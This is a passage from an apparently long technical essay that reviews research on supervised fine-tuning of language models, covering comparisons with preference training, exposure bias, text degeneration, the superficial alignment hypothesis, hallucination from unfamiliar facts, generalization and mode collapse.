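In Stiennon and colleagues' work on Reddit summaries, the supervised models came close to their demonstrators in quality, even though the researchers always took the most probable token. Labellers gave top marks to 20% of one supervised model's summaries, 23% of the references, and 45% of the summaries from a model of the same size trained on human feedback. In direct comparisons, labellers preferred a smaller feedback model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the larger feedback model's lead over supervised training.

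These results don't show whether the objective or the data was at fault. The supervised models learned only from the Reddit users' own summaries, while the feedback models also benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labellers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for a supervised baseline. The people who judged the summaries also seem to have come from the group whose comparisons trained the feedback models, so it is not very surprising that they preferred those models' summaries.

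*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) comes closer to the missing comparison. It reports fine-tuning one model on initial summaries and another on versions refined using written human feedback. Evaluators preferred the first model's output to human summaries 44% of the time and the second model's 51% of the time (both ±5 points). In direct comparisons, they preferred the second model's output to the first's 57% of the time. The gap is small relative to the margins, but it is in the direction we would expect if the data were at fault.

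### Drift from the training text

Longer answers contain more errors because they have more tokens. At an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer contains two errors on average.

Drift, also called exposure bias, is the risk that one error makes the next more likely, because the model has to continue from its own text. In the worst case, every token after the first error is also wrong, and a 200-token answer contains about 114 wrong tokens on average, compared with two without drift.

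Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from an expert's examples. Their best-known result is a bound that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

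Here $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the learner, and $J$ is the total cost over $T$ steps, each of which costs at most 1. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the learner's chance of choosing differently from the expert in the situations the expert encounters. The bound grows with $T^2$ because a longer sequence gives the learner more chances to make a mistake and leaves more later steps for a mistake to affect. With $T = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound allows an extra cost of 4, compared with 0.02 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. Doubling $T$ raises the bound from 4 to 16.

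In some problems, the damage from mistakes does grow this way. To avoid this, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and add those answers to the training data. How much worse the learner does than the expert then depends on how much damage one mistake does if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In writing, that damage varies a lot. A clumsy phrase may do no harm beyond its own sentence, while an opening sentence with the wrong diagnosis can spoil everything after it.

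Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation can avoid quadratic growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, which is the same cross-entropy loss as in SFT. The older bound takes the error rate per step as given. But the loss on a whole answer is the sum of its token losses, so fitting whole answers well limits the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the answer. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

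$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is now the expected reward instead of the cost, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length $T$ does not appear.

The length of the task can still affect the guarantee indirectly, through $|\Pi|$ and $R$. If the learner had separate parameters for every position, $|\Pi|$ would grow with length, but transformers share parameters across positions. $R$ would grow if we rewarded every token separately, but not if we give each answer a single score. The guarantee also gets weaker when the expert's choices vary, as human writers' choices do. Halving the shortfall then takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the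 learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The results for language generation were similar but less clear.

The theorem also assumes that the expert is among the candidate policies. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop this assumption, and the dependence on length comes back. Even if the candidates include a close approximation to the expert, next-token training may choose a much worse policy, and the gap can grow with sequence length. They prove that every objective that adds up losses token by token has this problem, not just likelihood. A different kind of estimator avoids it in principle, but takes too much computation to be practical.

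Drift is therefore a more serious worry when a small model has to copy a much stronger teacher than when a large model learns something well within its abilities. Poor demonstrations are a separate problem, because even where Foster and colleagues' guarantee holds, it ensures only that the model will be nearly as good as the expert it imitates.

### Why the most probable text is often bad

The best-known evidence that probable text need not be good predates the standard use of SFT. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue web pages and compared several ways of choosing each token. They counted how often the text got stuck in a loop and measured its perplexity under the same model, which is lower for more probable text.

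| Source of text | Perplexity | Stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token each time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The text the model rated most probable was extremely repetitive. Each time a phrase appeared, the model gave it a higher probability of appearing again. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid saying what the reader can already predict, so human writing rarely stays highly probable for long.

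Even a perfect model of human writing could produce strange text if we used it to generate the most probable sequence. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, although a typical sequence has about 60. Maximum likelihood training fits a model to the data's distribution, but it doesn't require us to generate the most probable text.

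Sampling from all the tokens caused the opposite problem, text that wandered into nonsense. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together get too much probability. Training does little to remove such a tail because removing it barely lowers the loss. If 1% of the probability at each position goes to nonsense, removing it lowers the loss by about 0.01 per token, or 0.4% of the 2.52 loss that corresponds to a perplexity of 12.38. If it isn't removed, about 87% of 200-token passages will contain at least one nonsense token.

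Nucleus sampling cuts off the tail of low-probability tokens during generation by sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 95%. Some of the tail may come from the model's design rather than the loss. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) suggests that one cause is the softmax bottleneck, a limit on which distributions a model's last layer can represent. The paper proves that discarding tokens whose probability is below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution.

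Others blamed the training objective. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) added a term that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. $C_t$ is a list of tokens to discourage, here those that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a second version, the model writes its own continuations, and the penalty applies to tokens in repeated phrases.

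Two models with almost the same perplexity can write very differently. "Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" describes a model trained on Wikipedia articles with the ordinary loss. The model was then fine-tuned for 1,500 updates, about half of them with a penalty for repeating sequences in its own continuations. Perplexity hardly changed, from 25.64 to 25.42. But when the model always chose the most probable token, the share of repeated four-word sequences in its continuations fell from 44% to 14%, compared with 0.6% in human text.

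Welleck and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective is a primary cause of degenerate text. Their human evaluation supports this only in part, because a better decoding method for the ordinary model removed much of the crowdworkers' preference for the new one. Crowdworkers preferred the best new model 82% of the time when both models used beam search. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling instead, they preferred the new model 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant. A small group of language researchers still preferred the new model 83% of the time in that comparison.

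Stiennon and colleagues tested whether people prefer more probable answers. They asked labellers to choose between pairs of summaries from models trained on human feedback, then checked which summary in each pair a supervised model rated as more probable. The model's ratings matched the labellers' choices no more than 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, and a larger supervised model did not reliably do better. A reward model, which is trained to predict such choices, matched 62% of them. The comparisons were hard because both summaries came from models already trained to produce what labellers prefer. Likelihood may well be more useful for telling a competent summary from a very poor one.

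### The reply from pretraining

Pretraining uses the same loss, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 could write fluent and often informative text before anyone trained them on human preferences. If likelihood had little to do with quality, it is hard to see why raising it on ordinary text would have produced such capable models. When a supervised model does badly, the cause may be its data, its size or the way we sample from it.

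The evidence that sampling caused degeneration is strong, at least for the repetitive text of 2019. Nucleus sampling reduced looping from 74% to under 1% without changing the model. Model size probably matters too, since a larger model can represent its target more closely and should then drift less. Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models trained on the same objective would fix degeneration, but their argument was about the most probable text, which developers do not have to generate.

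A pretraining experiment also supports the data explanation. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. With the ordinary loss, the models' text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. The researchers then trained models on the same text with a marker before each sentence showing whether an automatic classifier had rated it acceptable. When they started generation with the marker for acceptable text, the score fell to 0.0011. They were still maximising likelihood, but the data now contained information about quality. The experiment shows that likelihood training can use a quality label, but it doesn't show that this label was a good one, because the same classifier produced the labels and the final scores.

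I think this reply refutes the stronger version of the argument, that no amount of likelihood training on any data could produce answers people prefer. It is less effective against the weaker version, because each of these fixes needed someone to make a judgement about quality that the loss did not provide, by labelling sentences, improving the summaries or deciding which tokens to cut off.

The complaints of 2020 also don't show that developers need reinforcement learning. They make a better case for collecting human judgements than for any particular way of using them. Careless comparisons can spoil preference data just as careless demonstrations spoil SFT data. Any method that trains on the model's own text can address drift. Someone who reads "The meeting is on Thursday" can point to the wrong word, so a developer could lower the probability of that word directly, much as unlikelihood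 training does.

### What people write, what they approve of and what is true

Human approval is not the same as quality either. For example, many people write that humans use only 10% of their brains, which is a myth. A reader who believes the myth may prefer an answer that repeats it, and a reader with no opinion may prefer whichever answer sounds more confident. Likelihood training teaches a model to produce what people write, and preference training teaches it to produce what readers approve of. Both methods favor true answers only to the extent that those writers or readers know the truth and care about it.

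In OpenAI's 2019 work on summaries, labellers liked text copied from the original and often disagreed with the researchers about which summary was better. To reduce this disagreement, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and had them write down their interpretation of each summary before they saw the post. The written interpretations made it easier to notice when a summary read well but was ambiguous.

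On one set of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to difficult, subjective comparisons. Some of it may reflect differences in what people want from a summary, in which case there is no single ranking for any training method to learn.

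## Whether supervised fine-tuning teaches only surface form

The surface form of an answer is its wording, tone, length and layout, as distinct from the correctness of its content. Readers notice form at once but need time and knowledge to check content. Because most of the tokens in an answer carry wording rather than facts, critics suspect that SFT teaches models to sound like experts without increasing their expertise.

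The suspicion that SFT teaches only surface form covers three claims: that SFT teaches style faster than substance, that it can teach only style, and that it can damage knowledge or skills the model already had. Each claim needs different evidence. A model that picks up a tone from its first 100 examples may still learn algebra from the next 10,000. And if SFT makes a model lose facts, it has changed more than style.

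### Models that imitate ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on answers from OpenAI's models, which cost less than answers written by paid workers. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how well this kind of imitation works by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests.

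About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each one. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

The models did much worse on benchmarks with known answers. More imitation data brought no gain in general knowledge, coding or mathematics. On Natural Questions, which tests facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Meanwhile, the models' style moved steadily closer to ChatGPT's:

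| | Base model | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Another ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so its values are roughly the best an imitator could achieve. The models had fully acquired the authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, and raters without expert knowledge can easily mistake that tone for accuracy. The prompts also left out coding, because crowd workers cannot check it reliably, so the raters could not have discovered that the models were no better at it.

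Narrower imitation worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same base model on about 6,000 synthetic examples resembling Natural Questions, its score on that benchmark rose from 20% to 27%, which closed most of the gap with ChatGPT. The broad and narrow models were trained with the same loss function, so the broad models' failure had more to do with what their data covered than with the loss. Some of the change in both sets of scores may still reflect the form of the answers, because the benchmark accepts only exact matches. A model that has learned to chat may give the right name within a paragraph and be marked wrong.

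### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers. Three quarters came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves. They kept the prompts varied and the answers uniform in style. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of those with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also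 tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

A thousand examples can evidently turn a strong base model into a fairly good chatbot. This doesn't show that fine-tuning can't also teach new skills, because 1,000 answers to assorted requests give a model little chance to learn one. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that the early experiments showed superficial methods working to some degree but did not measure how much of alignment is superficial. The superficial alignment hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters variously appeal to small data sets, small numbers of changed parameters and clever prompts, without precisely defining "knowledge" or "capabilities".

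The evaluation is a further weakness, since people or models that compare chatbot answers may reward style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers using the prompt from the LIMA experiments, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%.

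In a similar test with multi-step factual questions, the judge did favour the more accurate model, so style doesn't always decide the judge's preference. But the problem also appears with other judges and tests. *Style Outweighs Substance*, by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, compared the preferences of language-model judges with direct measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and found no correlation.

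### Which words fine-tuning changes

Another way to look for superficial learning is to compare a fine-tuned model with its base model token by token. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) had a fine-tuned model write an answer, then gave the base model the same text up to each token and checked what it would have written next. They tested both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all or most of the parameters, and LoRA, which trains far fewer.

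Models fine-tuned with LoRA mostly wrote the same tokens the base model would have written. The differences came mainly at the start of sentences and in stylistic words such as "typically". Training on 326 times as much data did not noticeably improve the answers. With full fine-tuning, the differences appeared throughout the answer, and the answers became less accurate. GPT-4 rated a LLaMA-2 model trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual and more useful than one fully fine-tuned on 326,000.

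Many of the errors came from the training data. Four human experts examined 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from fully fine-tuned models and linked 87% of them to a training example about a similar concept. For LoRA, they linked 13.9% of 500 phrases. When asked for the largest and shortest words in English, one model reused parts of training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. These links depended on the experts' judgement, since searching for matching words often fails to find the source.

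Some of the errors came from copying a surface feature, the length of the training answers. A model fine-tuned on LIMA's long, detailed answers wrote at length even when it had little information to draw on, and made up details to fill the extra sentences. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the training answers, and the model they trained on the short versions was more factual and helpful, though less thorough.

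The LoRA results fit the claim that SFT teaches only style, but the full fine-tuning results do not, because those models learned content from the training set and then used it in the wrong places. Ghosh and colleagues restrict their conclusions to general-purpose instruction data and say that training for a particular domain or task may add knowledge and skills.

Style and substance also seem to become linked in instruction-tuned models. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), seven such models had to answer without using one common word or punctuation mark. Their answers became 14% to 48% less comprehensive, while base models under the same restriction showed no systematic loss. Writing the answer in two passes restored 59% to 96% of its length, so the instruction-tuned models could still produce much of the missing material. Chat models often go through preference training as well as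 SFT, so this result does not isolate the effect of SFT.

### Training on facts the model lacks

Goldberg objects that a model learns to make things up when reference answers contain information it lacks. Leo Gao raised this objection earlier, in the 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a version of it in a 2023 talk.

Maximum likelihood can teach a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a reference answer places the town of Benedict in Hubbard County, and the model has no idea where Benedict is. If it answers "I don't know" 90% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 50 counties, it gives the right one a probability of 0.002, for a loss of 6.2. If it always guesses, the probability rises to 0.02 and the loss falls to 3.9. The model can thus lower its loss by guessing more often, without learning anything about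 Benedict, and it may then guess on other questions too. If the reference is "I don't know" but the model does know the answer, training can instead teach it to withhold what it knows. To avoid both problems, the person writing the references would have to know what the model knows, which differs from one model to the next.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what unknown facts do to a model. They put short factual questions to a Google base model, PaLM 2-S, many times over with different solved examples in the prompt. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

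$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \, \frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3 \, \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here accuracy is a percentage, $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned to answer. If the set is half known and half unknown, learning the known half adds about 3.7 points and learning the unknown half subtracts about 4.2.

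The damage depended on how long training lasted, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped at the best score on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no damage, but after 50 passes the damage was large. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. Over the same period, its accuracy on questions that the base model had answered reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

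This is clear damage to substance, but Schulman's argument doesn't quite predict it, because that argument is about questions the model could never answer, and this model lost answers it used to give. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a learned habit of guessing could explain the lost answers. If it could, the kind of new fact the model was trained on should make little difference.

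Researchers invented places and taught a model which country each one was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. After 10,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts it had learned earlier fell by 10.3 points when the new places had realistic names and by 2.1 points when they had codes. After a million new facts, the drop was 39 points with realistic names and no more than 4 with codes. Names that were part realistic and part code led to drops in between.

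Interference between similar facts explains this pattern better than guessing does. A model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece may start to place Milan in Greece too, because it represents the two names in similar ways. But the experiment did not test whether SFT also makes a model less likely to output "I don't know", so Schulman's argument could still hold for questions the model never had an answer to.

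The forgetting is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the outputs of an earlier snapshot of the same model. In their main experiment, this cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. The damage was also milder when they trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples. Plain SFT lowered factual accuracy by 2.6 points relative to the base model, while SFT with the penalty raised it by 3.1 points.

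The same experiments are evidence against the claim that SFT can teach only style. In the main experiment, plain SFT taught the model the answers to about 95% of the training questions it could not answer before.

### Ten worked solutions

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so a confident tone should not raise the score. Even so, a change of format can look like a gain in ability. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on just ten worked solutions, then corrupted the solutions in various ways and trained again. They averaged the scores across five mathematics benchmarks.

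| Ten training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Solutions with the steps disrupted | 52.4 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Reasoning that does not match the answer | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

Wrong solutions helped almost as much as correct ones, so the examples probably taught the model little mathematics. It must already have been able to solve many of the problems and needed only to learn how to set out its work. Once the training data had ten examples from each source, adding more, up to 2,500, did not consistently improve results.

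Yang and colleagues describe this as imitation of format, but the format includes writing out the steps, which is more than surface form. Each written step gives the model an intermediate result to use in the next. Training on final answers alone taught the model to skip the steps, and its score fell to 8.3. Learning to write out a solution can therefore make a model more accurate without teaching it any new mathematics.

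Ten examples did much less for most models outside the Qwen family. On a slightly larger set of benchmarks, they raised Llama-3.1-8B from 3.6 to 11.2 and DeepSeek-Math-7B only from 9.9 to 10.2. The developers' instruction-following versions of these models scored 38.9 and 37.8. Format alone therefore did not close the gap, but the comparison doesn't show that SFT did, because the developers may have used other kinds of training too.

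### Copying another model's reasoning

Developers often fine-tune a smaller model (the student) on the long written reasoning of a stronger one (the teacher), a practice called reasoning distillation. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied what the student acquires from the teacher. They compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with six students trained on its output, and with the same six models before that training.

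People take longer to solve harder problems, and R1's reasoning was also longer on those problems. The correlation between its length and human response times was 0.64. For the student models distilled from R1, the correlation was 0.34, down from 0.53 before distillation. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per unit of accuracy as they had before. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the length of R1's reasoning but not the way R1 adjusts that length to the problem.

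Yet the students also became more accurate. Their average score across six kinds of task rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, and their score on syllogisms rose from 83.9% to 96.4%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 69.3% to 77.7%. Human response times are an unusual standard for a language model's reasoning, and someone who wants correct answers would choose the students over their earlier versions. The extra length requires more computation, but it evidently helped improve accuracy.

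Copying another model's style can also make a model worse. In experiments from May 2026, researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' answers to everyday chat requests, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The models mostly kept their scores for following instructions and for multiple-choice knowledge, but some did much worse at mathematics, with larger losses on harder problems. Qwen models got worse even after training on answers from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so weaker teachers don't fully explain the losses. Removing the few mathematics problems from the training data made no difference.

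The researchers then trained the damaged models a little more on chat answers that the same models had written before the damage. This usually restored most of the lost performance, even though the chat answers were unrelated to the benchmarks. A few everyday answers cannot teach olympiad mathematics, so most of the ability must have survived. The most likely explanation is that a model reasons best in its own style, and imitation had pushed it into a style it used badly. Recovery was less complete for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model when the researchers had trained all of its weights.

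### Skills that grow with more data

If SFT taught only style, a model's scores should stop rising once it had learned the style. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples, up to 15,000 depending on the task. Performance in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions kept improving, roughly as a power law:

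$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, for instance, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.6. The pattern has to end eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but it had not ended within the data they used.

They also had GPT-4o sort the errors. Most formatting errors disappeared within the first 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall as the data grew. This is good evidence that the model learns style first and then learns something beyond style.

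The results for Qwen probably differ because of the base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B specialises in mathematics and may have had little left to learn from a few thousand solutions, while a general-purpose Llama model had more. Beyond mathematics, Feuer and colleagues found that SFT had a large effect on their measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, and that the amount of data and the variety of prompts mattered most.

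A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis could reply that the extra examples still only bring out abilities learned in pretraining. This is hard to rule out, because nearly every skill builds on something learned earlier. But the loss cannot explain why fine-tuning would fail to teach new abilities, since pretraining teaches them with the same loss.

### Memorising and generalising

A model could also learn substance from SFT but fail to apply it to anything new. Chu and colleagues argued this in 2025 under the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), they trained models on a card game and on navigation tasks, and found that SFT steadily lowered performance on versions of the tasks that differed from the training data. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes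 this failure to a flawed reward implicit in the SFT gradient.

Later work mostly attributes these results to the experimental conditions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues did not train on long written reasoning, and that training ended early in a similar comparison in mathematics. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that much of the failure came from using the same instructions in every training prompt. If a game's instructions always count a king as 10, a model can fit the training data without using that line, and it will still count the king as 10 when a new prompt changes the value to 13. With varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks.

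The usual comparison also uses unequal amounts of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT trains on one correct answer per prompt, while reinforcement learning samples eight answers per prompt and scores them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve tasks in other areas, such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one answer per prompt did about as well as reinforcement learning at mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

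Hou and colleagues then ran SFT with more answers to the same problems. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had found, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks. It did about as well once they added 98,000 answers with wrong results, which may still contain useful steps. The larger data sets included more of the rarer solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and solved more questions with them. Much of SFT's supposed weakness therefore came from having only one reference answer per prompt.

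The source of the answers also mattered. The best mixture took 90% of its answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. Fine-tuning on this mixture gave better results on the other tasks than reinforcement learning did. This shows that SFT can pass on general reasoning, but not that it can replace reinforcement learning, because most of the answers came from a model that had already been trained with it.

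Part of the remaining gap may be due to surface form, with the model failing to switch formats rather than generalising poorly. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the model trained on one answer per prompt from the larger model scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model was probably failing to give its choice in the form the grading program expected.

SFT can teach more than style, since models have learned new facts from it and applied the reasoning they learned to other subjects. Models do learn style faster, so SFT can seem to teach only style when the data set is small or the judge is easily impressed by style. SFT can also damage a model's knowledge and reasoning, but it does not always do so. The worst losses came from long training on unfamiliar facts or from imitating another model's manner, and a penalty or a little of the model's own text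 prevented or reversed much of the damage.

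## Mode collapse and how much of it comes from supervised fine-tuning

A model can keep its knowledge through fine-tuning and still give almost the same answer every time someone asks the same question. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) mentions the common observation that ChatGPT seemed to have only a handful of jokes. The SFT loss may contribute to this, because it lowers the probability of every answer except the reference. It may not be the only cause, since chat models usually go through preference training and reinforcement learning too. Some loss of variety is also an improvement.

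### What counts as mode collapse

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few answers when many others are as good. To put a number on it, group the good answers to a prompt into kinds that differ in some way that matters, such as jokes with different punchlines. Let $q_i$ be the share of the model's good answers that belong to kind $i$. The effective number of kinds is

$$N = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Bigr)$$

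If all kinds are equally common, $N$ is the number of kinds. As one kind becomes more dominant, $N$ falls towards 1. A model has collapsed relative to its base model or a group of people if its $N$ is much lower than theirs on the same prompts.

Suppose a prompt has four good answers. The base model gives each a probability of 0.15 and spreads the remaining 0.40 over eight wrong answers. One fine-tuned model gives each good answer 0.25. Its entropy is much lower, but only because it no longer gives wrong answers, and $N$ is still 4. A second fine-tuned model gives one good answer 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. It gives no wrong answers either, but its $N$ is 1.2, so it has collapsed.

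Low entropy is not the same as collapse, since a model should be nearly certain about the capital of France. Entropy also varies within an answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the effective number of plausible next steps at each point and finds that it often falls as the text goes on. We should expect some of that fall, because an opening sentence rules out many continuations.

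Repeated wording is different from repeated meaning. A model that recommends the same restaurant in twenty different phrasings has collapsed in meaning but not in wording, while two recipes may share most of their words and still produce different dishes.

A sensible default can also look like collapse. Few people would want an assistant to switch between Celsius and Fahrenheit at random. Dierking and colleagues describe an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Such a default does little harm if the model drops it when the user asks for something else.

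### Measuring variety

Nobody can list every good kind of story, so researchers measure diversity by sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing them. The oldest measures divide the number of distinct n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, by the total number. For single words, "The film is dull" and "The movie is boring" score 0.75, because six of their eight words are distinct, even though the sentences mean nearly the same thing. "The film is dull" and "The film is great" have opposite meanings but score only 0.63. Longer texts repeat more words, so some versions adjust for length.

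To compare meanings, researchers use a separate model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated. The semantic diversity of $K$ answers is one minus the average similarity of all the pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

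where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. This measure has a weakness too, because two answers that take opposite sides on the same topic can have similar embeddings.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It is calculated by dividing every entry in the $K \times K$ table of similarities by $K$ and using the eigenvalues of the result in place of the shares in the formula for $N$. Sixteen identical answers score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. If twelve answers are identical and the other four are identical to each other but unrelated to the twelve, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75.

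For problems with a checkable result, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $\rho$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-\rho)^k$$

Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%. With sixteen attempts per problem, the first model still averages 50%, but the second almost always solves both. Pass@k therefore shows whether a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. It cannot show collapse among correct answers, because a model that writes the same correct solution sixteen times gets a perfect score.

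Readers may also notice patterns that these measures miss. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) reports collapse in how stories open and in how their emotional tone rises and falls, even in a model trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity.

### Early searches for the cause

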